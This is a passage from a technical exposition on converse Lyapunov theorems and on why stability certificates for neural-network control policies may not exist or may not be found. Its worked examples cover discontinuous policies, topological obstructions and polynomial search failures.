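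A lemma by José Luis Massera supplies a suitable $\alpha$ in general. It starts from a single sequence $s(0) > s(1) > \dots$ that tends to zero and bounds every trajectory from a ball around the goal, so that $|\phi(k,x)| \le s(k)$. Such a sequence exists because $g$ is continuous. Every state in a small closed ball converges to the goal, so its trajectory enters any given smaller ball at some step, and by continuity the trajectories of nearby states enter it at the same step. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the original ball, so all trajectories from it enter the smaller ball within some fixed number of steps, and stability keeps them close to the goal from then on.

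Now choose $\alpha$ to be continuous and increasing, with $\alpha(0) = 0$ and $\alpha(s(k)) \le 2^{-k}$ for every $k$. This is possible because each $s(k)$ is positive, so $\alpha$ can be positive there and still as small as needed. Every trajectory sum is then at most $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$. The rest of the earlier proof works with $\alpha(|x|)$ in place of $|x|^2$. Massera's version of the lemma also controls the derivatives of $\alpha$, which matters if $V$ is to be smooth.

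### The theorems and their conditions

Massera proved the first converse theorem for asymptotic stability in 1949, in continuous time, and by 1956 he and Jaroslav Kurzweil had each strengthened it. For discrete time, Kellett credits the first converse theorems to Sheldon Gordon, who published them in a journal in 1972. They come from his 1969 thesis, *The Stability Theory of Difference Equations Using Liapunov's Direct Method*, but there Gordon credits Aristide Halanay with the first such results. Zhong-Ping Jiang and Yuan Wang proved converse theorems for discrete-time systems with disturbances in 2002, and Kellett and Andrew Teel did so for systems in which a state can have several possible successors.

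| Theorem | Closed loop | Condition on the goal | Lyapunov function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov (1892) | $\dot{x} = Ax$ | Asymptotically stable | Quadratic |
| Massera (1949) | $\dot{x} = f(x)$, $f$ continuously differentiable | Asymptotically stable | Continuously differentiable |
| Kurzweil (1956) | $\dot{x} = f(x)$, $f$ continuous | Asymptotically stable | Infinitely differentiable, on the whole region of attraction |
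| Massera (1956) | $\dot{x} = f(x)$, $f$ continuous, one trajectory from each state | Asymptotically stable, with convergence from every state | Infinitely differentiable |
| Gordon | $x^+ = f(k,x)$, may change with time | Uniformly asymptotically stable: same rate from every starting time | May depend on time |
| Jiang and Wang (2002) | $x^+ = f(x) + d$, $f$ locally Lipschitz, $d$ a limited disturbance | Uniformly asymptotically stable under every allowed $d$ | Continuously differentiable |
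| Kellett and Teel | $x^+ = g(x)$, $g$ continuous | Asymptotically stable | Infinitely differentiable, on the whole region of attraction, with $V(g(x)) \le V(x)/e$ |

A function is locally Lipschitz if, near each point, its output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, 2020) states the Jiang–Wang result as an equivalence, so a system is stable under the disturbances exactly when such a Lyapunov function exists. The ordinary loop $x^+ = g(x)$ is the case with no disturbance.

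None of these theorems covers plain stability without extra conditions. If trajectories stay near the goal without converging, no function can strictly fall along them, and there may not even be one that never rises. Kellett notes that some stable continuous-time systems have such a function only if it may depend on time, and *Forward and Converse Lyapunov Theorems for Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2014) gives a stable discrete-time system with no continuous one.

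Because of the factor $1/e$ in the last row, Kellett and Teel's function also satisfies the stricter decrease condition that most people check, $V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x)$, for every $\kappa$ up to about 0.63. For those $\kappa$, every asymptotically stable continuous loop therefore has some function that meets the stricter condition, but a particular family may contain none. For $x^+ = x - x^3$, the function $x^2$ falls at every step, but with $\kappa = 0.1$ it breaks the stricter condition at every nonzero state within 0.22 of the goal. Every other quadratic breaks it there too, since in one dimension they are all multiples of $x^2$. Kellett also warns that the state need not shrink by a fixed factor when the function does. For $\dot{x} = -x^3$, the function $V = e^{-1/(2x^2)}$, with $V(0)=0$, satisfies $\dot{V} = -V$, so it decays exponentially while the state shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{2t}$.

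### Do neural policies meet the conditions?

Closed loops with neural controllers usually meet these continuity conditions. ReLU and tanh units are continuous. Networks combine them using sums and multiplication by constants, which preserves continuity, as does clamping the output to the motor's limits. If the plant $f$ is also continuous, then $g(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$ is continuous and the discrete-time theorems apply. These networks are also locally Lipschitz, so Jiang and Wang's condition holds if the plant is locally Lipschitz.

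The corners in ReLU networks matter for some of the older results. Massera's theorem of 1949 assumes a continuously differentiable right-hand side, so a ReLU policy in continuous time needs the 1956 versions. Gordon's proof that the Lyapunov function is Lipschitz differentiates the function with respect to the state, which works only if the loop is differentiable. Bof and colleagues also assume a differentiable loop for their finite sum, but only to get a Lipschitz bound, which ReLU loops also have on bounded sets.

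The policy must also depend only on the current state. A policy with memory, such as a recurrent network, meets this condition if the memory is counted as part of the state. In reinforcement learning, the policy often samples its actions at random during training. The theorems above apply to the fixed, deterministic version used afterwards.

A closed loop can be discontinuous even if its neural network is continuous. A plant with hard impacts changes velocity abruptly. If a pendulum policy receives the angle as a number between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, its input jumps when the pendulum passes the bottom. Using the sine and cosine as inputs avoids this jump. If the loop jumps only far from the goal, a Lyapunov function still exists near the goal, because the proof needs continuity only on a neighbourhood that trajectories do not leave. For loops that jump at the goal itself, *ISS-Lyapunov Functions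 for Discontinuous Discrete-Time Systems* (Grüne and Kellett, 2014) proves a converse theorem without assuming continuity, but the function it provides may also be discontinuous.

### One function for the whole region of attraction

The trajectory sum is finite everywhere in the region of attraction, but it can grow without limit towards the boundary. When it does, no sublevel set $V \le \rho$ covers the whole region. Vladimir Zubov rescaled the function so that it equals 1 on the boundary.

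His theorem concerns continuous time. An open set $\Omega$ around the goal is exactly the region of attraction if and only if there are continuous functions $W$ and $\Psi$ on $\Omega$ with these properties:

- $W(0) = 0$, and $0 < W(x) < 1$ at every other state in $\Omega$.
- $\Psi(0) = 0$, and $\Psi(x) > 0$ at every other state in $\Omega$.
- Outside any small ball around the goal, both functions stay above some positive number.
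- $W(x)$ tends to 1 as $x$ approaches the boundary of $\Omega$.
- Along trajectories, $\dot{W} = -\Psi(x)\,(1 - W)$.

The substitution $V = -\ln(1-W)$ explains the last condition. The rate of change of $V$ is $\dot{W}/(1-W) = -\Psi$, so $V$ is an ordinary Lyapunov function, equal to the integral of $\Psi$ along the trajectory. Since $W = 1 - e^{-V}$, states from which the integral is infinite have $W = 1$, and the region of attraction is the set where $W < 1$.

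Tedrake's example $\dot{x} = -x + x^3$ has a particularly simple $W$. With $\Psi = 2x^2$, the function $W = x^2$ satisfies the equation, because

$$2x(-x + x^3) = -2x^2(1 - x^2).$$

$W$ reaches 1 at $x = \pm 1$, which is where the region of attraction ends.

In general, Zubov's condition is a partial differential equation, $\nabla W \cdot f = -\Psi(1-W)$, and solving it exactly is rarely possible. Liu and colleagues train neural networks to approximate the solution and check the result with a verifier. Their method can certify larger parts of the region of attraction than polynomial methods do. In many of their examples, however, the verifier could not certify sublevel sets anywhere near $W = 1$. They attribute this to approximation errors and to a trade-off in network size, since smaller networks are easier to verify but larger ones fit the solution better. Their method also assumes that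 the goal is asymptotically stable. Zubov's theorem describes the full region of attraction only when that is true, so stability must be checked separately.

### What follows if no Lyapunov function exists

It is tempting to reason backwards: stable loops have Lyapunov functions, nobody can find one for this loop, so this loop is not stable. Written out for a region $R$ around the goal, a valid version of the argument runs as follows:

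1. The closed loop is continuous, and the goal is an equilibrium.
2. If the goal is asymptotically stable and $R$ lies inside its region of attraction, then a Lyapunov function exists on $R$.
3. No Lyapunov function exists on $R$.
4. Therefore the goal is not asymptotically stable, or some state in $R$ does not converge to it.

The network's architecture and the plant's equations determine whether the loop is continuous. If it is, then by the converse theorem an asymptotically stable goal has a Lyapunov function on some region around it. That region may be smaller than the one searched. In Tedrake's example, the goal is asymptotically stable, but $[-2,2]$ is too large a region for a Lyapunov function to exist. Showing that the goal is not asymptotically stable would require ruling out a function on every region around it. Even that would not prove instability. The loop $x^+ = -x$ alternates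 between two points at the same distance from the goal, so it is stable but has no Lyapunov function.

A failed search doesn't establish the backwards argument's claim that no Lyapunov function exists. That claim covers every continuous function on the region, while a search covers only one family of functions for a limited time.

A finite sample of states, however large, can rule out every function $V$ only if it contains a closed cycle or a second resting state. Each sampled state $x_i$ requires $V(g(x_i)) < V(x_i)$, and finitely many such requirements contradict each other only if they form a loop, as in $V(a) > V(b) > V(c) > V(a)$. Without a loop, we can choose values that decrease along each chain of states, and some continuous function takes those values. For example, the steps from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and from $(0,2)$ to $(2,0)$ ruled out every quadratic earlier, but a function with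 the value 2 at both starting states and 1 at both successors satisfies both requirements.

A sample that rules out every Lyapunov function contains a trajectory that never reaches the goal. That trajectory is enough to show that the loop is not stable, so no converse theorem is needed. Direct proofs of instability also use the loop's motion, either by analyzing it near the goal or by finding a function that grows along it.

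### Why the formula is not a shortcut

The converse theorems come with a formula for $V$, but it is hard to use in place of a search because it contains infinite trajectories. Its value is finite only if those trajectories converge quickly enough, and we don't yet know whether they converge at all. *Lyapunov functions for Morse-Smale synchronisation diffeomorphisms* (2025) describes converse proofs as typically non-constructive for this kind of reason. Kellett compares the theorems to Claude Shannon's result on noisy communication channels, which proves that a code achieving the best possible rate exists but does not provide one.

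A simulation can compute only the start of the sum, which shows little about whether the full sum is finite. After 100 steps, the sum is about $91x^2$ for the stable loop $x^+ = 0.999x$ and $111x^2$ for the unstable loop $x^+ = 1.001x$. The full sum is about $500x^2$ for the stable loop and infinite for the unstable one.

A sum cut off after $N$ steps can still serve as a candidate. It decreases from a given state exactly when the state $N$ steps later is closer to the goal. A verifier can try to prove this for the whole region, and if it succeeds, the goal is asymptotically stable. The proof has to cover $N$ successive copies of the closed loop, each containing the whole network, and the verifier's estimates usually become looser with every copy.

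The required $N$ is also not known in advance. The formula $(\ln K)/\lambda$ requires the constants of exponential stability, a stronger property than the one in question. If the check fails for a given $N$, the loop may be unstable or may need a larger $N$. The two-variable loop fails with four terms and passes with five, while an unstable loop fails with any number.

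## Which policies have no certificate although they never diverge?

A closed loop can keep every trajectory bounded and still have no Lyapunov function. The converse theorems guarantee one when the goal is asymptotically stable and the loop is continuous. If either condition fails, a Lyapunov function may not exist, in which case a richer family of candidates or a better verifier won't help. This can happen even when every simulated run ends at the goal.

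### Every run reaches the goal, but the goal is unstable

The polar-coordinate example in the first section showed that convergence does not imply stability. Its angular part, at double speed, describes a joint that can turn through a full circle, with its goal at $\theta = 0$:

$$\dot\theta = 1 - \cos\theta.$$

The joint only turns one way, so if it starts just past the goal, it has to go all the way round to reach it. Bhat and Bernstein (2000), in *A topological obstruction to continuous global stabilization of rotational motion*, use the same loop at half the speed as an example of a goal that attracts every state without being stable.

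This loop has no Lyapunov function. The trajectory that goes once round the circle approaches the goal both forwards and backwards in time. A continuous $V$ with $V(0) = 0$ and $V > 0$ elsewhere would be close to zero at both ends of this trajectory, so it can't decrease all the way along. Near the goal, $-\theta$ does decrease along every trajectory, but it isn't a Lyapunov function because it is negative on one side.

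A simulation can miss the instability if it is too short or if only its final state is checked. The exact solution is $\cot(\theta/2) = \cot(\theta_0/2) - t$. If the joint starts 0.01 radians past the goal, it has reached only 0.02 radians after 100 time units, so it appears to be at rest in a short run. After 200 units it is on the opposite side, and after 400 it is back within 0.01 radians of the goal. The instability shows up only in the largest distance from the goal during the run.

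The circle isn't essential. R. E. Vinograd published an example on the ordinary plane in 1957:

$$\dot{x} = \frac{x^2(y-x)+y^5}{(x^2+y^2)\big(1+(x^2+y^2)^2\big)}, \qquad \dot{y} = \frac{y^2(y-2x)}{(x^2+y^2)\big(1+(x^2+y^2)^2\big)}.$$

Both rates tend to zero at the origin, so the loop is continuous there. Every trajectory converges to the origin, but one that starts at $(0, 0.001)$ climbs to a height of about 0.8 before it turns back, and one that starts a thousand times closer climbs just as far. The argument about $V$ at the two ends of a trajectory applies here too.

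Each small push past the goal makes the joint go all the way round again, and under constant noise it never settles. No Lyapunov function of any family exists on any region around the goal, so the failed search reflects a real defect in the policy.

### The state stays close but never settles

A frictionless oscillator, $\dot{x}_1 = x_2$, $\dot{x}_2 = -x_1$, moves in circles around the goal. The function $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is constant along every trajectory, which proves that the goal is stable. But each trajectory returns to its starting state after $2\pi$ time units, so the goal is not attractive and no function can strictly decrease along the trajectory.

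Simulation results depend on the solver. The simplest method, explicit Euler, multiplies the distance from the goal by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$ at each step of length $h$. With $h = 0.01$, the distance grows by 65% over 100 time units under explicit Euler and shrinks by 39% under implicit Euler. The policy looks unstable in the first simulation and convergent in the second, but it is neither. Halving the step length exposes the error, because it also halves the rate of growth or decay.

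Such an exact balance is fragile, since a little friction makes the oscillator converge and a little energy input makes it diverge. A more durable case is a policy that ignores one of the state variables. If a policy balances a pole on a cart but ignores the cart's position, the cart can come to rest anywhere, so no Lyapunov function exists for a goal that includes a particular position. If the cart's final position doesn't matter, the remedy is to leave it out of the goal.

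### The policy settles beside the goal

Ordinary reward training doesn't force a network's output at the goal to equal the holding action exactly. In the earlier example, the plant was $x^+ = 2x + u$ and the policy gave the loop $x^+ = 0.72x$. If an error of 0.01 is added to every action, the loop becomes $x^+ = 0.72x + 0.01$, and every trajectory converges to about 0.036 instead of 0.

From the goal, the next state is 0.01. Any candidate $V$ is zero at the goal and positive at 0.01, so $V$ rises at the goal and, by continuity, at nearby states. The converse theorems don't apply because the goal is not an equilibrium. It is worth evaluating the network once at the goal to check for this before any search. Subtracting the network's output at the goal, as Yang and colleagues do in their policy formula, removes the offset.

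Policies that choose from a short list of actions often can't settle. Suppose the only actions for the same plant are $-1$, 0 and 1, and the policy picks $-1$ above $1/3$, $1$ below $-1/3$ and 0 in between. A state that starts between $-2/3$ and $2/3$ stays there. But near the goal the policy picks 0 and the plant doubles the distance, so the goal is unstable. From $1/5$ the state goes to $2/5$, $-1/5$, $-2/5$ and back to $1/5$.

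A computer simulation wrongly shows the state converging to zero. Standard double precision stores 0.2 as a fraction with denominator $2^{54}$. Each step halves the denominator without rounding, so after 54 steps the state is exactly zero and stays there. The same happens from every starting number in this interval that the computer can store, although almost every real starting state keeps moving forever. Adding a tiny random disturbance at each step removes the false convergence.

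A policy that misses its goal in this way may still have a certificate for something slightly different. Kellett gives the example

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2 + (1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2)x_1, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_1 + (1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2)x_2.$$

The origin is unstable, and every other trajectory approaches the circle of radius 1. The function $(x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1)^2$ is zero on that circle and decreases over time from every other state except the origin, so it certifies that these trajectories converge to the circle. Rawlings (2022), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, likewise defines stability for a set of states, provided that trajectories starting in the set never leave it.

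The engineer therefore needs to know how far from the goal the system settles. An offset of 0.036 may be well within tolerance, in which case the right response is to certify convergence to a small set around the goal. Searches that exclude a small ball around the goal already do roughly this. If the ball contains the point where the system settles, they can succeed on a policy that has no Lyapunov function for the goal itself.

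### No continuous policy can reach the goal from every state

For some plants the difficulty lies in the shape of the state space. A pendulum's angle lives on a circle, because turning through 360° brings it back to the same position. Bhat and Bernstein prove that no continuous policy that depends only on the state can make the upright position asymptotically stable with the whole state space as its region of attraction. The result is for continuous time, and the argument for the pendulum goes like this:

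1. Suppose such a policy exists. Take all the states with zero velocity, one for each angle. They form a circle.
2. Let the closed loop run from all of them at once, and record only the angles. Nearby starts stay close over any finite time, so at every moment the recorded angles form an unbroken loop.
3. Because the goal is stable and attracts every state, there is one finite time after which all these trajectories are close to upright. The loop then lies within a short arc.
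4. Count how many times the loop winds round the circle. At the start the answer is one. It is always a whole number, so it can't change while the loop deforms continuously. But a loop inside a short arc winds round zero times, which is a contradiction.

The circle is not contractible, meaning that it can't be shrunk continuously to a point within itself. Neither is any other compact manifold (a closed, bounded shape without edges, such as a sphere or torus). Bhat and Bernstein's theorem uses this fact, so it also covers double pendulums, spherical pendulums, spacecraft orientation and essentially any mechanism with a joint that turns all the way round. The theorem holds even if the policy has a continuous memory.

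Step 3 needs stability as well as convergence. A joint that follows $\dot\theta = 1 - \cos\theta$ turns only one way and converges to $\theta = 0$ from every starting state. But at any given time, the trajectory from some starting state is still on the far side of the circle, so the loop of states never shrinks to a short arc.

A continuous policy that makes the goal asymptotically stable must therefore have some starting state from which the system never reaches the goal. For $\dot\theta = -\sin\theta$, that state is $\theta = \pi$, where the joint is balanced between turning left and right. Random simulations almost never start there. From a millionth of a radian away, the joint takes about 14.5 time units to come within 90° of the goal, so the only sign in simulation is an occasional slow run. Bhat and Bernstein found that some published spacecraft controllers described by their designers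 as globally stable also had a second equilibrium.

The theorem doesn't hold for every discrete-time loop. For example, a map that sends all angles to zero in one step is continuous and asymptotically stable everywhere. A motor can't do this to a physical pendulum, whose state changes continuously between samples. The winding argument therefore still applies if the policy is continuous and holds each action until the next sample.

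The obstruction only rules out a certificate that covers the whole space. For $\dot\theta = -\sin\theta$, the function $1 - \cos\theta$ decreases along trajectories everywhere except at 0 and $\pi$, so it certifies convergence to 0 from every starting state except $\pi$. That is enough for most engineers, as long as the region they try to certify excludes $\pi$.

Treating the angle as an ordinary number that grows with each turn only appears to avoid the problem. The policy $u = -k\theta - c\omega$, where $\omega$ is the angular velocity and $k$ and $c$ are positive, then gives a linear closed loop with a quadratic Lyapunov function on the whole plane. But $4\pi$ and 0 are the same position, and the policy treats them as different. A pendulum already at its goal with a recorded angle of $4\pi$ therefore rotates back two full turns before it stops, which Bhat and Bernstein call unwinding.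 The certificate is correct, but it applies to a state space in which each physical position appears many times.

### Policies that jump

A policy that jumps avoids the obstruction. *On topological properties of closed attractors* (2025) notes that a single jump is enough to bring a pendulum upright from every state. Other tasks also need more than continuous feedback, and *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (2021) makes this point about the unicycle, a standard model of a wheeled robot that can't move sideways.

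Rawlings gives a discrete-time example in which the next state is $(x_1 + u,\; x_2 + u^3)$. The policy has to choose a negative $u$ when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both positive, and a positive $u$ when both are negative. On any path between these two regions that avoids the goal, a continuous policy therefore outputs $u = 0$ at some state, and the system never leaves that state. Such states exist arbitrarily close to the goal, so no continuous policy makes the goal asymptotically stable.

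When a network scores a short list of actions and takes the best one, its output also jumps wherever the highest-scoring action changes. Gruene and Sigurani (2014) observe that feedback from a finite set of actions typically leads to discontinuous Lyapunov functions as well.

The decrease condition itself needs care here. Take the loop $x^+ = x/2$ for $x \le 1$ and $x^+ = (1+x)/2$ for $x > 1$. The function $|x|$ falls at every state except the goal, but a run from 3 goes to 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on towards 1, and never reaches the goal. In the proof of Lyapunov's theorem, the drop per step had a positive minimum away from the goal because the loop was continuous. Without continuity the condition has to demand that minimum explicitly:

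$$V(g(x)) \le V(x) - \alpha(|x|),$$

where $\alpha$ is continuous, zero at zero and positive elsewhere.

With this condition, an asymptotically stable loop may have no continuous Lyapunov function. Consider

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} (0, |x|) & \text{if } x_1 \neq 0, \\ (0, 0) & \text{if } x_1 = 0.\end{cases}$$

Every trajectory reaches the goal within two steps and never moves further away than it started, so the goal is asymptotically stable. States at distance $r$ from the goal with $x_1 \neq 0$ all move to $(0, r)$ in one step, so $V(0,r) \le V(x) - \alpha(r)$ for each such state $x$. If $V$ is continuous, letting $x$ approach $(0, r)$ gives $V(0,r) \le V(0,r) - \alpha(r)$, which is impossible. A discontinuous function does work. If $V$ is $2|x|$ when $x_1 \neq 0$ and $|x|$ when $x_1 = 0$, it falls by $|x|$ at every step. *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan,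 Bates and colleagues, 2016) proves that such functions are enough for asymptotic stability if they are continuous at the goal.

The lack of a continuous Lyapunov function matters in practice because a tiny disturbance can prevent convergence. Suppose a disturbance adds $10^{-6}$ to $x_1$ at every step. Then $x_1$ is never zero, so the second branch never applies, and a state that starts at distance 1 from the origin never comes closer. In a simulation without the disturbance, the state reaches the origin exactly in two steps.

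*On the Robustness of KL-stability for Difference Inclusions* (Kellett and Teel, 2006) proves that this connection is general. In discrete time, stability is robust exactly when a smooth Lyapunov function exists, and even a continuous one implies robustness. Robust means that the loop remains asymptotically stable under all sufficiently small disturbances, whose permitted size may shrink to zero at the goal. A continuous Lyapunov function $V$ implies robustness because, if $V$ drops by at least $\alpha(|x|)$, a small enough disturbance changes $V$ by less than half of that, so $V$ still drops. The other direction, from robustness to a smooth Lyapunov function, is a converse theorem. *A smooth Lyapunov function from a class-KL estimate* (Teel and Praly, 2000) proves the continuous-time counterpart.

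An asymptotically stable loop with a continuous plant and a continuous policy is therefore always robust to some extent, although the margin may be tiny. For discontinuous loops, Kellett and Teel (2002), in *On robustness of stability and Lyapunov functions for discontinuous difference equations*, propose testing a regularised loop. In that loop, a state at a discontinuity may move to its own successor or to any limit of the successors of states approaching it. In the example above, $(0, r)$ may then move to the goal or stay at $(0, r)$ forever. The second trajectory never converges, so the original loop's stability is not robust.

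*Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003) constructs predictive controllers whose asymptotic stability has "absolutely no robustness". Arbitrarily small disturbances can stop the state from converging when the controller's optimisation constrains the state, or when the controller plans only a few steps ahead and must end the plan in a prescribed place.

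A discontinuous policy can still have a continuous Lyapunov function. Allan and colleagues give a predictive controller whose control law and cost function are both discontinuous, and prove that it is robust. By Kellett and Teel's equivalence, the closed loop therefore has a smooth Lyapunov function. So finding a discontinuous Lyapunov function is not evidence that no continuous one exists.

A policy can have a certificate and still have little margin for sensor error. Suppose a joint's angle $\theta$ runs from $-\pi$ to $\pi$ and the policy removes 1% of the measured angle at each step. The policy jumps at the bottom, $\theta = \pm\pi$, where the direction of turning switches. The function $\theta^2$ has the same value on both sides of the jump and falls by about 2% per step, so it certifies the entire circle, which is impossible for a continuous policy. But one step near the bottom covers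 only 1.8°, so a sensor error slightly above 0.9° that changes sign at every step can keep the joint hopping from one side of the bottom to the other indefinitely. If the policy samples ten times as often and removes 0.1% per step, an error of just over 0.09° is enough.

Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues prove in *Hybrid MPC* that when a policy without memory must choose between two targets, or between two ways round an obstacle, measurement noise no larger than the distance covered in one step can hold the state near the boundary between the choices, or make a vehicle hit the obstacle. Faster sampling makes this worse. With a single target and a continuous policy, they find no such effect, and the final error stays proportional to the noise. As a remedy, they have the controller remember its earlier plan and switch only when a new plan is better by a set factor.

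An engineer should therefore take the absence of a continuous Lyapunov function more seriously when the policy is discontinuous, even if every simulation converges. Repeating the simulations with small disturbances takes little effort, but random noise may miss the problem, because in the wrapped-angle example it appears only when the error alternates in step with the joint.

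## Why can a certificate exist and still not be found?

A search can fail even though the policy is stable and has a Lyapunov function. Sometimes the function lies outside the family being searched, as when quadratics failed to certify a region where piecewise quadratics succeeded. Sometimes the search tests a stricter condition than stability requires.

### A stable system that no polynomial certifies

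The family can be infinitely large and still contain no Lyapunov function. Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo published the standard example in 2011:

$$\dot{x} = -x + xy, \qquad \dot{y} = -y.$$

This is the system behind the eight-neuron candidate in the first section. Every trajectory converges to the origin, and $V = \ln(1+x^2) + y^2$ proves it. With $s = x^2/(1+x^2)$, the rate of change is

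$$\dot{V} = \frac{2x(-x+xy)}{1+x^2} - 2y^2 = -2\,(y^2 - sy + s).$$

If $x \neq 0$, then $0 < s < 1$. The bracket is a quadratic in $y$ with discriminant $s^2 - 4s < 0$, so it has no real root and is always positive. If $x = 0$, the bracket is just $y^2$. So $V$ decreases everywhere except at the origin. It also grows without limit in every direction, so its sublevel sets are bounded and together cover the whole plane.

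Now suppose that some polynomial $P$ were a Lyapunov function on the whole plane.

1. The system has an explicit solution, which appears in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018): $x(t) = x_0 \exp\!\big(-t + y_0(1-e^{-t})\big)$ and $y(t) = y_0e^{-t}$.
2. Start at $(k, \alpha k)$ with $k > 1$ and $\alpha > 0$. At time $\ln k$ the state is $(e^{\alpha(k-1)}, \alpha)$.
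3. $P$ must have fallen in the meantime, so $P(e^{\alpha(k-1)}, \alpha) < P(k, \alpha k)$.
4. The right-hand side is a polynomial in $k$, so it grows no faster than some fixed power of $k$.
5. $P$ must depend on $x$, because it is zero at the origin and positive on the rest of the $x$-axis. For all but finitely many $\alpha$, then, $P(x,\alpha)$ is a non-constant polynomial in $x$. It is positive, so it grows at least in proportion to $x$, which makes the left-hand side grow exponentially in $k$.
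6. For large enough $k$, the left-hand side is larger than the right, which contradicts step 3.

With $k = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$, the trajectory from $(10, 10)$ reaches about $(8103, 1)$ after 2.3 time units. The squared distance $x^2+y^2$ rises from 200 to about 66 million, while the logarithmic function falls from 104.6 to 19.0. *On Algebraic Proofs* also proves that no ratio of two polynomials is a Lyapunov function for this system. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) attributes the failure to "fast growth rates" far from the origin.

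### Polynomials on a bounded region

Searches usually cover a bounded region, where polynomials do much better. For the same system, the quadratic $x^2 + cy^2$ decreases at every nonzero state in the ellipse $x^2 + cy^2 < 6.75c$. Raising $c$ stretches this ellipse as far as needed in the $x$ direction, but the ellipse never extends beyond $|y| = 2.6$.

Covering larger values of $y$ requires a polynomial of higher degree. The quantity $xe^y$ decays exactly as $e^{-t}$, so $x^2e^{2y} + cy^2$ is another Lyapunov function for any $c > 0$. Replacing $e^{2y}$ with its degree-10 Taylor polynomial gives a degree-12 polynomial that decreases along trajectories wherever $y < 4.8$, except at the origin. For any bounded region there is a polynomial that works, but no single polynomial works for all of them.

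*Exponentially Stable Nonlinear Systems have Polynomial Lyapunov Functions on Bounded Regions* (Peet, 2007) proves that if a continuous-time loop with $n$ state variables is exponentially stable on a ball, and its equations have $n+2$ continuous derivatives, then it has a polynomial Lyapunov function on that ball.

The proof is hardest near the goal. Standard approximation theorems provide polynomials within any fixed error of a known Lyapunov function. But that function and its rate of decrease both shrink to zero at the goal, roughly like $|x|^2$, so any fixed error exceeds them close enough to the goal. Peet therefore keeps the function's Taylor expansion at the goal, up to second order. The remainder is small compared with $|x|^2$, so he divides it by $|x|^2$, approximates the result with a polynomial, and multiplies back. The error then shrinks in proportion to $|x|^2$ as well.

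*A Converse Sum of Squares Lyapunov Result with a Degree Bound* (2012) adds a bound on the Lyapunov function's degree for exponentially stable polynomial systems on a bounded set. Neither result covers a typical ReLU policy, because the closed loop is not differentiable at the network's corners. Such a policy may still have a polynomial Lyapunov function, but these theorems do not guarantee one.

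Exponential stability matters too. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, give a two-variable system with cubic equations that has no polynomial Lyapunov function on any region around the goal, however small. In polar coordinates it is

$$\dot{r} = r^3(-1 + 5\cos 2\theta), \qquad \dot{\theta} = r^2.$$

As the angle turns from $-39°$ to $39°$, the distance from the goal grows about 34-fold. It shrinks by more than that over the rest of the half-turn, so after each half-turn the distance is about 4% of what it was before. Shrinking the region does not help, because the system behaves the same way at every scale. A trajectory that starts a thousand times closer follows the same path, a thousand times smaller and a million times more slowly.

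A Lyapunov function has to offset the 34-fold growth by being much larger at some angles than at others. The function $H = r^2e^{-5\sin 2\theta}$ does this, and $\dot{H} = -2r^2H$. Polynomials cannot vary steeply enough around the circle. To see why, take a positive polynomial whose terms all have degree $2N$, and let $p(\theta)$ be its values on the unit circle. Define

$$g = \frac{p'}{2Np}, \qquad w = 1 - 5\cos 2\theta - g.$$

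If the polynomial never rises along trajectories, then $w \ge 0$. The average of $w$ around the circle is 1, so its Fourier coefficient at frequency 2 has size at most 1. Liu and Fitzsimmons prove that the same coefficient of $g$ has size less than 1 for every degree, so the coefficient of $w + g$ must have size less than 2. But $w + g = 1 - 5\cos 2\theta$, whose coefficient has size $5/2$, so the polynomial must rise along some trajectory. A further argument about lowest-order terms extends the result to all polynomials and to every function that equals its own Taylor series near the goal. They also checked the main result in the proof assistant Lean.

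A slightly different family does contain a certificate. The function

$$(x^2+y^2)\left(\frac{x^2-xy+y^2}{x^2+xy+y^2}\right)^{5}$$

is a Lyapunov function for the cubic system on the whole plane. Allowing division therefore solves the problem here, although it did not help with the 2011 example.

### Neural networks near the goal

Neural networks are a more flexible family. On a bounded region, a network with enough tanh units can match any continuously differentiable function and its gradient to within any fixed error. As with polynomials, an approximation within a fixed error can still violate the Lyapunov conditions near the goal. The system $\dot{x} = -x$, whose goal is $x = 0$, has the Lyapunov function $x^2$. The function $x^2 + 0.01x$ matches it on $[-1,1]$ to within 0.01 in both value and slope, but is negative between $-0.01$ and 0 and rises along the trajectory from $-0.004$ to the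 goal.

*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) considers an asymptotically stable goal and any invariant region whose trajectories converge to it. It proves that some network satisfies the Lyapunov conditions on almost all of that region outside an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the goal. Searches often leave out a small ball around the goal because of rounding errors, but there may also be no ordinary network that satisfies the conditions inside that ball.

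One solution is to build the right behaviour near the goal into the network. *Learning Maximal Regions of Attraction on Compact Sets using Taylor Lyapunov Networks* (2024) does this with a quadratic part. Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, covers a wider class of systems with the form

$$H(x) = V_0(x)\,e^{N(x) - N(0)},$$

where $V_0$ is a Lyapunov function that already works near the goal and $N$ is an ordinary tanh network. The exponential is always positive, so $H$ is positive wherever $V_0$ is. At the goal the exponential equals 1 and changes smoothly, so close enough to the goal the decrease of $V_0$ outweighs any change in the exponential. $H$ therefore falls near the goal whatever the weights of $N$, although the size of that neighbourhood depends on them. Away from the goal the decrease has a positive minimum, and ordinary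 approximation is good enough. Liu proves that networks of this form can certify sets that together fill the whole region of attraction. The theorem assumes a continuously differentiable loop in continuous time, so it covers tanh policies but not ReLU policies with corners in the region. It also assumes that the loop's leading terms at the goal are asymptotically stable by themselves.

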